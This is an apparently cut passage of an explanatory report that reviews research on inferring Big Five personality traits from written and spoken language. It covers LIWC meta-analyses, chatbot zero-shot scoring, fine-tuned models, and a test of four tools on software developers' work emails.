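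Separate norms correct for differences in averages, but not for changes in how people rank relative to each other. Mehl and colleagues could check for such changes because they had two days of recorded conversation from the same 90 students who wrote the essays. Students who used many positive-emotion words in conversation were only slightly more likely to do so in their essays, with a correlation of .16. The correlation was .18 for negative-emotion words and .08 for total word count.

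Short samples alone could have produced the low correlations for emotion words. With reliabilities like those in the Serbian study, positive-emotion words would correlate only about .23 between the two settings, and negative-emotion words about .12, even if the medium made no difference. Total word count, by contrast, was among the most stable measures in both Serbian samples, so a correlation of about .6 was possible. Mehl and colleagues found only .08, which means that talkative students didn't tend to write longer essays.

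The same marker can also correlate with different traits in different media. Mehl and colleagues measured how personal and immediate each student's language was, with a high score for many "I" words and present-tense verbs and few long words. This style correlated .24 with extraversion and .00 with neuroticism in conversation, but −.06 and .24 in the essays. With only 90 students these figures are imprecise, and the researchers chose traits and word categories that they expected to behave differently in public and in private. Other links, such as the one between swearing and low agreeableness, held in both settings. Still, a weight learned from private writing may be wrong for conversation even when the norms are right. Work email has features of both, so a vendor needs to test its weights on email before using them on a colleague's inbox.

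## How strongly word use is related to personality

A stable word count is useful for judging a colleague's personality only if it is related to the trait. Single studies are weak evidence of such relations, because LIWC produces dozens of categories and some of them will correlate with a trait by chance. *You are what you tweet* (Qiu, Lin and colleagues, 2012) compared the tweets of 142 people with their Big Five self-reports and found 26 statistically significant correlations out of 245, of which about 12 would be expected by chance alone.

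A meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies, is a better guide. *The kernel of truth in text-based personality assessment* (Koutsoumpis et al., 2022) was the first meta-analysis on LIWC and the Big Five. It combined 31 samples totaling 85,724 people and correlated each of the five traits with 52 categories of English words, for 260 trait-category pairs.

### Correlations with self-reports

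The best word category for each trait correlated between .08 and .14 with people's self-reports, ignoring the sign. The correlation was weakest for extraversion (social words, .08) and strongest for agreeableness (anger words, −.14). All the categories together explained an average of 5.1 percent of the variance in a trait.

Koutsoumpis and colleagues corrected these figures for the limited reliability of the questionnaires. Without the correction, according to their supplement, anger words correlate −.11 with agreeableness, and the categories together explain 3.8 percent. A vendor who checks text scores against a real questionnaire can expect results closer to the uncorrected figures.

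The correction may also overstate the correlation for agreeableness. Some samples used a ten-item questionnaire with two items per trait, and its alpha for agreeableness is about .40. Alpha is often low for such short scales even when people's answers are stable, and a low alpha makes the corrected correlation larger.

Neither set of figures corrects for error in the word counts, and that error can be large. In the Serbian essays, the rate of anger words had a reliability of .33 across ten texts. If that were typical, people's long-run use of anger words would correlate about −.24 with agreeableness (−.14 divided by the square root of .33). A psychologist studying whether disagreeable people use angrier words over the years should use this corrected figure, but the uncorrected −.14 applies to a manager, who has only the messages a colleague actually wrote.

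The pooled correlations are much smaller than some of the early correlations that scoring formulas are based on. Anger words correlated −.23 with agreeableness among Yarkoni's bloggers, but only −.11 in the pooled data. The other two categories in the invented formula for the software team's message, "we" words and positive emotion, have pooled correlations with agreeableness of .06 and .09. If the three categories are unrelated to one another, the best formula that combines them would correlate only about .15 with the questionnaire.

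Even the 5.1 percent is a best case, because it assumes the weights that fit the pooled data best, and a vendor's weights come from other data. The figure varies by trait:

| Trait | Variance in self-reports explained (corrected) |
|---|---|
| Openness | 6.7% |
| Agreeableness | 6.5% |
| Conscientiousness | 5.1% |
| Emotional stability | 3.7% |
| Extraversion | 3.4% |

Of the five traits, extraversion is the least strongly related to word use, although human observers judge it best. Personality is also more strongly related to what people talk about than to their grammar. Content-word categories explained an average of 3.7 percent of the variance and function-word categories 1.3 percent, though there were 37 content categories and only nine function categories. These limits apply to LIWC's categories, not to text in general, since trained models can also use individual words and phrases.

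### What readers infer from the same words

The correlations were much larger when someone else had rated the person. The best category for each trait then correlated between .18 and .39, and the categories together explained 38.5 percent of the variance. Observers' ratings can be more accurate than self-ratings, so this result may support inferring personality from text. But if the observers based their ratings on the same words that the program counted, the correlations may partly reflect how those words influenced the observers.

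Qiu and colleagues use the lens model, which Egon Brunswik developed in the 1950s, to describe the problem. In this model, a trait is visible only through cues, such as swearing. Cue validity is the correlation between a cue and the trait, which is usually measured by self-report. Cue utilisation is the correlation between the cue and the reader's judgement. If readers believe that people who swear are disagreeable, they will rate them that way, and utilisation will be high even if the belief is false. A reader's judgement is accurate only to the extent that the cues are valid and the reader uses them correctly.

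The observer figures in the meta-analysis measure cue utilisation. They come from only five studies with 1,637 people, and in at least three of these the raters were strangers who had read or heard the people's words:

- Qiu and colleagues had eight students read each person's tweets for one month, with pictures and profile information removed.
- Mehl, Gosling and Pennebaker (2006), in *Personality in its natural habitat*, recorded snippets of sound from the daily lives of 96 people over two days, and judges rated the people from the recordings.
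- Biel, Tsiminaki and colleagues, in *Hi YouTube! Personality Impressions and Verbal Content in Social Video*, paid online workers to watch one minute of a person's video blog. They then counted words in a transcript of the whole video.

Wording explains a large share of such ratings because the raters had little other information. In the video study, raters could also see faces and hear voices, so a correlation there between swearing and low agreeableness may partly reflect an angry tone. A manager can't use these results to infer how long-standing teammates would rate a colleague.

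The ratings agreed only weakly with people's self-reports. In the study of daily recordings, the combined ratings of six judges correlated with self-reports at .21 to .41, depending on the trait. In the largest of the five studies, which had 942 people and one rater per person, the correlations were .03 to .13. Qiu and colleagues found significant agreement for agreeableness and neuroticism when they averaged the ratings of all eight readers, but for no trait when they used a single reader's ratings.

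Some cues were related to observers' ratings but had almost no relation to self-reported personality. In the supplement's uncorrected figures, observers rated people who used more sexual words as less agreeable (−.25), but those people's self-reported agreeableness was no different (.00). Swearing correlated .16 with observers' ratings of extraversion and .02 with self-reported extraversion. Observers also rated people who often used "I" as less conscientious (−.16), but those people hardly described themselves that way (−.02).

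The 38.5 percent for observers' ratings is also much less certain than the 5.1 percent for self-reports. Both averages come from analyzing the narrower word categories. Adding the broader categories should change little, because they largely count the same words again. It raised the average for self-reports only to 5.3 percent, but it raised the average for observers' ratings to 48.0 percent. The figure for rated agreeableness rose from 39 to 64 percent. Some of the underlying correlations are also very imprecise. For example, the 95 percent confidence interval for the correlation between swearing and rated agreeableness runs from −.71 to −.07.

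### How accurate readers are

The lens model gives a rough limit on how accurate readers can be if they rely on word categories alone. If "I" words were the only link between a writer's emotional stability and a reader's impression of it, the trait and the impression would correlate at the product of validity and utilisation, −.09 × −.24, or about .02. All the categories together explain 3.8 percent of the variance in self-reports and 24.2 percent in observers' ratings, both uncorrected. These shares correspond to correlations of .19 and .49, whose product is about .10. Readers would reach that limit only if they gave every category the right relative weight.

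Readers can do better than word counts by understanding the text, for example when someone describes a party they gave. *Perceptions of personality in text-based media and OSN* (Tskhay and Rule, 2014) is a meta-analysis of how well strangers judge personality, covering 1,268 judges and 3,599 people. It separated plain writing from social network profiles, which usually include photos. The table gives the results for writing as Fisher's *z* values, which are almost the same as correlations when they are this small.

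| Trait | Agreement between readers | Accuracy | 95% interval for accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | .30 | .33 | .01 to .65 |
| Conscientiousness | .26 | .11 | .01 to .20 |
| Openness | .21 | .07 | −.05 to .19 |
| Neuroticism | .21 | .07 | −.02 to .16 |
| Agreeableness | .26 | .03 | −.07 to .12 |

Accuracy here means the correlation between the readers' combined ratings and the writer's self-report or, in some studies, a mixture of self-report and ratings by people who knew the writer. Excluding extraversion, the average correlation is only .07. Even the result for extraversion is unclear, because results varied widely across the nine studies behind it.

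Tskhay and Rule conclude that people accurately judge every trait except neuroticism, but this is true only when profiles are included. They found no significant difference between writing and profiles, but they had so few studies of writing that they could easily have missed one.

Agreeableness, the trait the manager cares about, shows the widest gap between readers' agreement and their accuracy. Readers agreed with one another about who was agreeable, but their ratings were almost unrelated to measured agreeableness. Two managers who independently form the same impression of a colleague from the colleague's emails may just share a stereotype about how nice people write.

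### The best-supported markers

Koutsoumpis and colleagues call a marker a "kernel of truth" if it correlates with both self-reports and observers' ratings. Only 20 of the 260 pairs of word category and trait qualified, and the table lists all 20. A minus sign means that people who use words in that category more score lower on the trait.

| Trait | Word category | Self-report, uncorrected | Self-report, corrected | Observers, corrected |
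|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | Words of more than six letters | .09 | .11 | .09 |
| | Total number of words | .06 | .07 | .18 |
| | Time | −.06 | −.06 | −.11 |
| Conscientiousness | Negative emotion | −.10 | −.12 | −.30 |
| | Swearing | −.10 | −.11 | −.35 |
| | Anger | −.09 | −.10 | −.32 |
| | Body | −.05 | −.06 | −.19 |
| Extraversion | Positive emotion | .06 | .07 | .17 |
| | Friends | .06 | .07 | .07 |
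| | Sexual words | .05 | .06 | .16 |
| Agreeableness | Anger | −.11 | −.14 | −.35 |
| | Positive emotion | .09 | .10 | .19 |
| | Swearing | −.09 | −.10 | −.39 |
| | Negative emotion | −.08 | −.10 | −.35 |
| Emotional stability | "I" words | −.09 | −.10 | −.29 |
| | Anxiety | −.09 | −.09 | −.13 |
| | All pronouns | −.07 | −.08 | −.27 |
| | Negations ("not", "never") | −.07 | −.08 | −.13 |
| | Sadness | −.06 | −.06 | −.09 |
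| | Articles ("a", "the") | .05 | .05 | .09 |

Most of these links make sense, and few can be flukes, since the self-report columns are based on about 84,000 people. But observers' ratings often correlate with the use of a word far more strongly than its validity justifies. Swearing, for example, is a weak sign of low conscientiousness, but its correlation with observers' ratings is about three times as strong as its correlation with self-reports.

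The markers also separate the traits poorly, so they have poor discriminant validity in the terms of the first section. Anger words, swearing and negative emotion words indicate low agreeableness and low conscientiousness about equally well, and negative emotion words are linked to low emotional stability as strongly as to low conscientiousness (−.12 for both). A colleague whose messages contain many such words could be inconsiderate, careless or anxious, and a manager can't tell which from these counts.

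Negative emotion is missing from the table's rows for emotional stability because the five observer studies gave too uncertain a result. Several other categories are missing for the same reason. A missing category may still be a valid marker, and the self-report figures are better evidence of whether it is.

### What makes the correlations stronger or weaker

Koutsoumpis and colleagues tested ten characteristics of the studies, and each changed some of the correlations. The correlations tended to be stronger in longer texts, as expected, since short texts have more chance error. Text length ranged from about 43 words per person in one sample to about 115,000 in Yarkoni's blogs.

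Older versions of LIWC also tended to give stronger correlations. People high in openness used fewer words about the home, with a corrected correlation of −.16 in studies that used the 2001 dictionary, −.07 with the 2007 dictionary and −.03 with the 2015 one. Revisions to the dictionary may have weakened the link. The early studies may also have used different kinds of writing, or their results may have been exaggerated, as early results in a new field tend to be. Whatever the cause, a vendor who applies weights from a 2010 paper to counts from the current program can't assume that the weights still work.

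The strength of some of the best markers depended on how formal the language was. The researchers compared informal language, such as everyday conversation and social media posts, with everything more formal. Anger words correlated −.15 with conscientiousness in informal language but only −.05 in the rest, where the confidence interval included zero. Social words correlated more strongly with agreeableness in the more formal language (.13) than in informal language (.05). Only two of the self-report samples were fully formal, like a job interview or a student assignment, so the comparison provides little evidence about polished business writing.

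The total number of words correlated .23 with extraversion in speech but only .03 in writing. This helps explain why the observers relied so heavily on the number of words when they rated extraversion (.27 uncorrected), since at least two of the five observer studies used speech. A manager therefore can't judge how outgoing a colleague is from the length of their emails.

These differences call for caution because ten characteristics and 260 pairs make 2,600 possible tests, and about 130 of them would be significant by chance. The supplement reports the ten strongest effects for each characteristic, which are the most likely to be exaggerated. The characteristics also overlap, since studies of spoken language are likely to involve informal language.

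### "I" and narcissism

An early study gave some support to the common assumption that people who say "I" a lot are self-centred. In *Narcissism and the use of personal pronouns* (1988), 48 people talked for about five minutes on any topic, and those who scored higher on a narcissism questionnaire tended to use more first-person singular pronouns. With 48 people, a correlation has to be about .28 or larger to be statistically significant, so a small study that finds a significant link will usually overstate its strength.

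Carey, Brucks and colleagues (2015), in *Narcissism and the Use of Personal Pronouns Revisited*, tested the popular belief that narcissistic people say "I", "me" and "my" more often. They studied 4,811 people in five laboratories, using five measures of narcissism, two languages, and tasks that ranged from private to public and from personal to impersonal. The overall correlation was .01, and it was also near zero within each kind of task and for each of the three pronouns. This is strong evidence against the belief, at least for grandiose narcissism, the openly boastful kind that most people have in mind.

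Other words are slightly better markers. Holtzman, Tackman and colleagues, in *Linguistic Markers of Grandiose Narcissism*, analysed texts by 4,941 people and found that the strongest positive markers were words about sports, "you" words and swear words.

Vulnerable narcissism, which combines self-absorption with insecurity, is the one form of narcissism that does go with saying "I". *Notes from the Underground* (Holtzman, Klibert and colleagues, 2024) reports a correlation of .12. But neuroticism accounted for the link, so "I" is better understood as a sign of distress than of vanity.

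### "I" and negative emotion

The evidence is much better for the link between first-person singular pronouns and negative emotion. Tackman and colleagues (2019), in *Depression, negative emotionality, and self-referential language*, pooled data on 4,754 people from six laboratories and registered their analysis in advance, so they could not pick the most favorable result afterwards. Depression correlated .10 with the use of these pronouns (confidence interval .07 to .13). The correlation was similar for negative emotionality, the general tendency to feel bad that is at the core of neuroticism.

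Depression and negative emotionality overlap, so Tackman and colleagues tested each one's link with "I" words while holding the other constant. The link with depression shrank substantially, but the link with negative emotionality did not. Frequent use of "I" therefore seems to indicate a general proneness to distress rather than depression in particular. This fits the correlations between "I" words and emotional stability (−.09) in the larger meta-analysis and neuroticism (.15) in the synthesis by Holtzman, Klibert and colleagues. They suggest that rumination, or repeatedly going over the same worries, explains part of the link.

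The link between first-person pronouns and proneness to distress depends on the situation, and it was absent when people communicated about something impersonal. In the University of Arizona's *Frequent 'I-Talk' May Signal Proneness to Emotional Distress*, Tackman contrasts talking about a recent breakup with describing a picture. The link appeared for "I" and "me" but not for "my", although LIWC counts all three in one category. Routine work messages such as "I have attached my report" are closer to describing a picture than to discussing a breakup, so this marker may have no validity in them.

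### Positive and social words and extraversion

Extraverted people write about other people and use cheerful words only slightly more than introverted people do. In the pooled self-reports, extraversion correlates .07 with social words and .06 with both positive-emotion words and words about friends. Koutsoumpis and colleagues also found a less obvious correlation of −.07 with tentative words such as "maybe" and "perhaps", which is as strong as the one with social words.

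Observers relied on some of these cues more than others. Their ratings of extraversion correlated .14 with positive-emotion words but only .06 with social words, which was not significant. Emotional words in general, pleasant or unpleasant, correlated more strongly with observers' ratings (.18) than with self-reports (.04). Observers apparently took any expression of emotion as a sign of extraversion, including anger, which extraverts express no more than other people do.

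Saying "I" is a weak sign of distress in personal contexts, not a sign of grandiose narcissism. Cheerful words and social words are both signs of extraversion, but each category explains only about half a percent of its variance.

### Whether self-report is the right standard

LIWC's developers argue that these correlations may be small because self-reports and word use capture different things, even if both are valid. A questionnaire asks people for their considered view of themselves, while their choice of words may reflect habits they aren't aware of. If so, a low correlation is no more evidence against word counts than against questionnaires.

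This argument is reasonable, and the evidence on observers lends it some support. If colleagues' ratings can predict job performance better than self-ratings do, other measures might too. But the argument only removes an objection. The same defense could be made of any measure that fails to match self-reports, including a count of the letter *e*, so it isn't evidence that word counts measure personality.

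The missing evidence would have to come from a criterion independent of both the questionnaire and the text. For agreeableness, this might be ratings by teammates who know the person mainly face to face, or a record of disputes with clients over the following year. Researchers would need to fix the scoring formula in advance and apply it to people whose data wasn't used to build it. The word score should then predict the criterion better than the self-report alone does, including among people with similar jobs, since an employee who handles complaints will write more angry words and have more disputes. The observer ratings in the meta-analysis can't be used as this criterion, because the raters had read or heard the words.

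The study of Korean call-centre workers was a partial test of this kind, because LIWC percentages explained some of the variance in daily stress that Big Five scores did not. But the workers rated their own stress and wrote about it in their diaries on the same day.

The reply also does little to help a vendor who sells Big Five scores. The usual formulas take their weights from correlations with questionnaire scores, so they are built to reproduce self-reports. If word use captures something else, a formula fitted to self-reports is the wrong way to measure it, and "agreeableness" may be the wrong name for the result.

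## Whether trained models and chatbots read personality better

LIWC's categories together explain only about 4 percent of the variance in people's self-reported traits, but a fixed word list misses much of what a person writes, and trained models and chatbots use more of it. A trained model learns from many people's writing and questionnaire scores which words go with a trait. A user can also give a chatbot the text and ask for a rating. Researchers call this zero-shot scoring because the language model gets no scored examples to learn from.

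### Models trained on people's own words

The models that Mairesse and colleagues trained in 2007 relied mostly on LIWC's categories. An open-vocabulary model instead counts every word and short phrase that enough writers use. It can also count topics, which are groups of words that tend to occur in the same posts. Researchers then test the model on people they left out of training.

With thousands of words to choose from, some will match the questionnaire scores in the training data by luck. A common remedy is ridge regression, which chooses the weights *w* that make this quantity as small as possible:

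Σ(y − ŷ)² + λΣw²

Here *y* is a person's questionnaire score and *ŷ* is the model's prediction. The second term penalises large weights, so a word gets a large weight only if this improves the predictions enough to outweigh the penalty. A larger λ increases the penalty.

The large early studies used posts by Facebook users who had taken a Big Five test through the myPersonality app. In *Personality, Gender, and Age in the Language of Social Media* (2013), Schwartz, Eichstaedt and colleagues trained and tested an open-vocabulary model on posts by about 75,000 people. Its scores correlated roughly .3 to .4 with the questionnaire, compared with .2 to .3 for a model limited to LIWC's categories. In 2015, Park and colleagues reported a similar model whose scores correlated about .38 on average with self-reports. Its scores for the same people six months apart correlated about .70, within the range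 that questionnaires reach over several weeks. Eichstaedt and colleagues later compared fixed lists with open vocabularies on about 66,000 Facebook users. The methods gave broadly similar pictures of each trait, but open vocabularies handled words with several meanings better.

A correlation of .38 explains 14 percent of the variance, so this was progress. In 2021 Moreno and colleagues found lower correlations when they pooled 23 estimates of how well computerised measures of written language match self-reports. The averages ran from .26 to .30, depending on the trait. The Facebook models were also tested under easy conditions, because the people in the test used the same site as the people in the training data, whereas a manager would be applying the models to work email.

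### Chatbots and Facebook posts

Zero-shot scoring needs no training data from the user. Peters and Matz tested it on Facebook posts with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users* (2023). The scores correlated with self-reports at .29 to .33, according to *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026). Trained models had achieved similar correlations.

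Marengo, Montag and Settanni (2025), in *Inferring Personality From Social Media Activity Using Large Language Models*, also checked whether such ratings are stable. They collected two years of Facebook activity from 1,214 Italian users, most aged 18 to 25. In their prompt, they described each trait with adjectives such as "talkative" and "reserved", listed one year of a person's posts in date order, and asked for five ratings from 1 to 7. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-4o each rated every person's year of posts ten times.

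Both models gave similar ratings when the prompt was repeated. The reliability of a single rating was .90 to .98 for Gemini and .64 to .89 for GPT-4o, and the reliability of an average of ten ratings was about .95 or higher for both. The table shows how those averages compared across years, across models and with the users' self-reports. The year-to-year and self-report figures use the two models' combined ratings.

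| Trait | Between years | Between models | With self-report | With self-report, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | .57 | .83 | .23 | .27 |
| Agreeableness | .51 | .76 | .14 | .24 |
| Conscientiousness | .44 | .64 | .17 | .23 |
| Neuroticism | .46 | .58 | .13 | .18 |
| Openness | .60 | .79 | .20 | .31 |

The two models agreed with each other much more than either agreed with the users. Human strangers show the same pattern when they share a stereotype, and the models may share one too, since both learned from large amounts of human writing. So a manager who gets the same verdict on a colleague from two chatbots has little more evidence than one chatbot would provide.

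Part of the shortfall comes from the questionnaire, which has only ten items, two per trait, and alphas ranging from .70 for extraversion to .32 for agreeableness. The last column corrects for this low reliability, but probably by too much, because alpha is a poor guide to such short scales. The true values therefore probably lie between the two columns. Even the corrected correlations average only .25. The equivalent for LIWC's categories in the pooled data is about .23, but that assumes ideal weights, whereas the chatbots had no weights to fit.

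### Interviews about stressful events

Facebook posts may be poor material for inferring personality. *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?* (Zhu, Jin and Coifman, 2025) used transcripts of 555 interviews in which American adults talked about recent emotional and social experiences. In the same session, 518 of them also completed a ten-item Big Five questionnaire. GPT-4.1 Mini, a Llama model from Meta and a DeepSeek model rated the transcripts.

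The ratings were again highly repeatable but not very accurate. GPT-4.1 Mini rated 50 of the people three times, with reliabilities from .81 to 1.00. But the highest correlation between any model's trait score and the questionnaire was .25, for conscientiousness. The highest for a single questionnaire item was .27, for "tends to be lazy".

*Benchmarking Personality Inference in Large Language Models Using Real-World Conversations* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) added a newer model, GPT-5 Mini, which did no better; the correlations were still weak. A follow-up, *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models* (Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues, October 2026), reports that GPT-5 Mini's correlations ranged from −.09 for extraversion to .16 for conscientiousness. Telling it to reason step by step before answering made almost no difference. These were small, cheap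 versions of the models, so the largest ones might have done better.

The researchers may have weakened the 2025 results by removing "stopwords", a standard list of common words that includes "I" and "not". A chatbot that receives "happy" where the speaker said "not happy" will make the same mistake as LIWC. For the follow-up, though, the researchers kept the transcripts in conversational form, including the interviewer's questions, and the correlations were no higher.

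Zhu and colleagues argue, more convincingly, that the models mistook temporary circumstances for lasting traits. One participant described a week full of recruitment events and outings with friends, and a model rated that person's extraversion at 4.5 out of 5, while the participant's own score was 2.0. With only the first 100 words of a transcript, most correlations were below .06. With 1,000 words they reached .22, but the full transcripts, which averaged about 3,000 words, brought no clear further gain. More talk about the same week gives little information about how someone behaves in other weeks.

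### Diaries and streams of thought

*Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text* (Wright, Ringwald and colleagues, 2026) reports much better results for zero-shot scoring. Seven commercial language models scored daily video diaries and recordings of people's streams of thought. The average of the models' scores agreed best with self-reports. *Stories of Your Life as Others* (Wigler, Tsfasman and Matej Hrkalovic, 2026) gives the correlation for the streams of thought as .415.

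That correlation is about as high as a relative's. In Connelly and Ones's pooled data, averaged over the five traits, one friend's ratings correlate .35 with a person's self-ratings, and one family member's correlate .43. According to the University of Michigan's *Say what’s on your mind*, AI may understand people better than those closest to them do. Wright and colleagues did not test that. They had no ratings from the participants' own friends and relatives, and their comparison relies on figures from other studies. They found that older text-analysis methods performed much worse than the models, and that the models' scores predicted daily behaviour and mental health outcomes to some extent.

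The samples were small, just over 160 people in all. *Scalable, context-sensitive psychiatric assessment with large language models and brief diaries* (Ringwald, Taxali and colleagues, 2026) analysed diaries by 108 people from the same diary sample. If Wright and colleagues used all 108, only about 55 people supplied streams of thought. With 55 people, a correlation of .42 for a single trait has a 95 percent confidence interval from about .17 to .62. An average over five traits is more precise, but the result needs repeating with more people.

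In the later diary study, the method worked on short personal accounts. Each day, participants spoke for about a minute about the day's most significant event, including who was there, how they behaved and how they felt. The researchers scored the transcripts for signs of mental health problems instead of the Big Five. Over about 15 diaries of 120 words each, the scores correlated .42 on average with the participants' own daily ratings. Both covered the same days, which probably raised the correlation. But the scores were also related to problems that interviewers had identified before the diaries began, so they reflected more than participants' mood during those two weeks.

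### The same answers scored four ways

These studies differ in too many ways to show which scoring method is best, but Yang and Li (2026), in *From direct scoring to cue integration*, compared several methods on the same text. At workplace training sessions, 374 people looked at a picture of numbered characters. They said aloud which character was most like them at work, with family and with friends, and which they liked most and least. About a day earlier, they had filled in a 60-item Big Five questionnaire with alphas of .82 to .89, a much better criterion than a ten-item questionnaire.

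Yang and Li scored the transcripts in four ways:

- They fitted a ridge regression to LIWC's categories.
- They fitted another to embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model computes to represent a text's meaning.
- They asked GPT-5.4 for zero-shot ratings.
- They had a language model pick out evidence for each trait and note whether the speakers were describing themselves, then trained a regression to turn that evidence into scores.

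| Trait | LIWC | Embeddings | GPT-5.4, zero-shot | Evidence plus training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | .09 | .26 | .46 | .44 |
| Agreeableness | −.06 | .12 | .18 | .24 |
| Conscientiousness | .11 | .04 | .09 | .29 |
| Neuroticism | .06 | .08 | .13 | .20 |
| Openness | −.08 | .10 | .14 | .15 |

LIWC's correlations average close to zero. The test put LIWC at a disadvantage, because about 300 people are too few to learn good weights for 93 categories, while GPT-5.4 needed no training. GPT-5.4 did well only for extraversion, and its correlations for the other four traits average .13. The task suits extraversion because choosing the character you most resemble in a group of friends is close to rating your own sociability.

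The ratings were also badly wrong for the people a manager would most want to identify. The 38 people who rated themselves least agreeable gave themselves an average of 2.4 on a nine-point scale. GPT-5.4 gave them an average of 6.8, higher than the whole sample's average self-rating of 6.1. Any score with low validity puts extreme people near the middle, but this one put disagreeable people above it. For every trait except extraversion, giving everyone the sample average would have produced smaller squared errors than GPT-5.4's ratings.

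Subtracting a fixed amount from a chatbot's agreeableness ratings would not solve this, because the direction of the error depends on the text. Models overrated agreeableness in the interviews that Zhu and colleagues studied but underrated it in the Facebook posts that Marengo and colleagues studied.

### Fine-tuning and better questions

Fine-tuning means training an existing language model further on examples, in this case texts paired with trait scores. In *Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Chawota, Speer and colleagues (2026) compared methods of scoring a large set of answers to open-ended personality questions. Fine-tuned models agreed most with self-reports and zero-shot scoring agreed least, though every method had some validity. Wigler and colleagues cite a correlation of .53 for a fine-tuned model in a similar study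 of 904 people by Speer and colleagues, and .37 for a model that Dai and colleagues fine-tuned on more than 58,000 job interview answers.

Chawota and colleagues found that questions designed to bring out a particular trait worked better than generic ones, because people's answers then revealed more about that trait. When they trained models to predict ratings of the answers themselves, the correlations averaged .83. The models could therefore reproduce judgements of a text very well, and the main limit was how much the text revealed about its writer.

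An experiment by Wigler and colleagues supports this using stories generated from known personality scores. One language model turned the questionnaire scores of each of 290 real people into a detailed character description, and GPT-4.1 told a life story in that character. Another model then scored the story without access to the description. Its scores correlated .75 on average with the original questionnaires. A language model can evidently recover traits from a text that contains many signs of them. But models may share conventions about how an agreeable character talks, and real people don't write from a description of their own test results. Wigler and colleagues say the result is not comparable with those for human writing.

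Some fine-tuned models have done almost as well on real speech, but there are reasons to doubt the figures. In the October 2026 follow-up, a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 Mini reached correlations of .72 for conscientiousness and .63 for agreeableness, though its correlations for openness were slightly negative. A correlation of .72 is high, since two Big Five questionnaires often agree no better than that. The interviews also came from five groups, among them firefighters, people with multiple sclerosis and first-year students, and the groups answered different questions. A trained model can easily tell a firefighter from a student, so if average conscientiousness differed between the groups, the model could predict it partly by recognising the group.

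Another result in the follow-up fits this suspicion. A simpler trained model predicted conscientiousness better after training on 82 interviews (.58) than on all 414 (.48), which could happen if the useful signal were coarse and easy to learn. Zhu and colleagues suggest that untuned settings may partly explain the difference. Testing the models within a single group would show how much of their accuracy remains.

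Hussain, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Language-based personality assessment from life narratives*, avoided mixing such different groups. They used life-story interviews with about 1,400 adults aged 55 to 64 and a 240-item questionnaire. Their best model explained 30 to 52 percent of the variance, depending on the trait (correlations of about .55 to .72). Without a small added network that combined successive passages of each interview, the same fine-tuned language model explained only 2 to 19 percent. That is a surprisingly large gain from a modest change, and Wigler and colleagues cite a correlation of only about .40 for another model trained on what appear to be the same interviews. The safer estimate is .40 until someone repeats the result.

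### Why the results differ so much

Using several models explains little of the difference between Wright's .42 and the correlations of about .2 found elsewhere. If *k* models each correlate *v* with a trait and *c* with one another, their average correlates with the trait at:

v × √(k / (1 + (k − 1)c))

If seven models' ratings each correlate .20 with a trait and .70 with one another, their average correlates only .23 with the trait, because averaging cancels only the errors that the models don't share. In the Facebook study, combining Gemini's and GPT-4o's ratings never improved on the better of the two by more than .01.

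The questionnaire explains somewhat more of the difference. Correcting for its low reliability raised the average correlation in the Facebook study from .17 to .25, still well short of .42. GPT-5.4's zero-shot ratings of the picture task had an average correlation of only .20 with scores on a 60-item questionnaire.

What people talked about, and on how many occasions, probably matters more. In the diaries, people described how they had behaved and felt on about 15 different days. The stress interviews contained more words in total but came from one sitting, and a firefighter's account of a frightening call may reveal more about the job than about the firefighter. On Facebook, people choose what to show an audience. The direct evidence comes from Chawota and colleagues, who compared different writing prompts. The rest comes from comparing studies that also differ in their participants and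 models, and chance may have improved the results of the small study by Wright and colleagues.

A colleague's work messages may cover many days, as the diaries do, but people write them to get work done and have little reason to describe how they felt. If a manager asked the colleague to keep a diary for scoring, the colleague could write it to make a good impression, as people can on a questionnaire. To find out how accurate these tools are on messages written without an assessment in mind, researchers have to test them on actual work messages, such as the developers' emails to which the tools have already been applied.

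## What the evidence shows for colleagues' writing at work

*Using Personality Detection Tools for Software Engineering Research* (Calefato and Lanubile, 2021) is the most direct test of personality scoring on work messages. It compared the scores from four ready-made tools with the self-reports of 50 software developers and found almost no agreement. The study is too small to prove that the developers' emails contained no signs of personality, and its text cleaning removed many of the words that LIWC relies on. But the tools also disagreed with one another about the same emails, and these limitations do less to explain that.

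### Four tools and 50 developers

The developers worked on projects of the Apache Software Foundation, which keeps public archives of its mailing lists. Calefato and Lanubile invited 1,000 people who had each written at least 10,000 words on these lists to fill in a 20-item Big Five questionnaire. Only 61 responded, and the researchers dropped 11 for failing attention checks or answering too fast. They collected 1,543 emails written by the remaining 50 and removed quoted text, signatures, lines of code and some common words, which left an average of 1,111 words per person.

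They then ran four tools on the text:

- LIWC, with its percentages converted into trait scores by formulas from Yarkoni's study of bloggers
- Personality Recognizer, which Mairesse and colleagues built from student essays, using LIWC's categories and some other word features
- IBM Personality Insights, a commercial service developed on tweets
- TwitPersonality, a research tool trained on Facebook posts

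The table shows how the scores correlated with the developers' self-reports.

| Trait | LIWC | Personality Recognizer | IBM | TwitPersonality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | −.06 | −.04 | −.05 | .02 |
| Conscientiousness | −.06 | −.03 | .02 | −.15 |
| Extraversion | −.33 | .06 | −.16 | −.11 |
| Agreeableness | −.15 | −.12 | .00 | .15 |
| Neuroticism | −.09 | .14 | −.07 | – |

TwitPersonality gave all 50 developers the same neuroticism score, 2.60 out of 5, so no correlation could be calculated for that trait. Its average error was still only 0.77 points, practically the same as the best tool's. A vendor who advertises a low average error may therefore be selling a tool that gives everyone a middling score.

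The four tools' scores did not correlate as they would if the tools measured the same traits. The 27 correlations between pairs of tools average −.01, and the highest is .34. Short texts are a poor explanation for this, because all four tools processed the same words. Even the two tools that use LIWC's categories had an average correlation of only .03. They differ mainly in their weights, which come from blogs in one case and student essays in the other. A manager who switched tools could get opposite scores for a colleague from the same emails.

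### What 50 people can show

With so few people, chance alone can change a correlation substantially. The 95 percent interval on Fisher's *z* scale is ±1.96/√(n − 3), or about ±.28 as a correlation when 50 people show a correlation of zero. In the pooled studies, single LIWC categories correlate with self-reports at about .10, and the best combination of all categories reaches only about .19. True correlations of that size could easily have produced most of the figures in the table. Researchers would need about 350 people to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation of .15.

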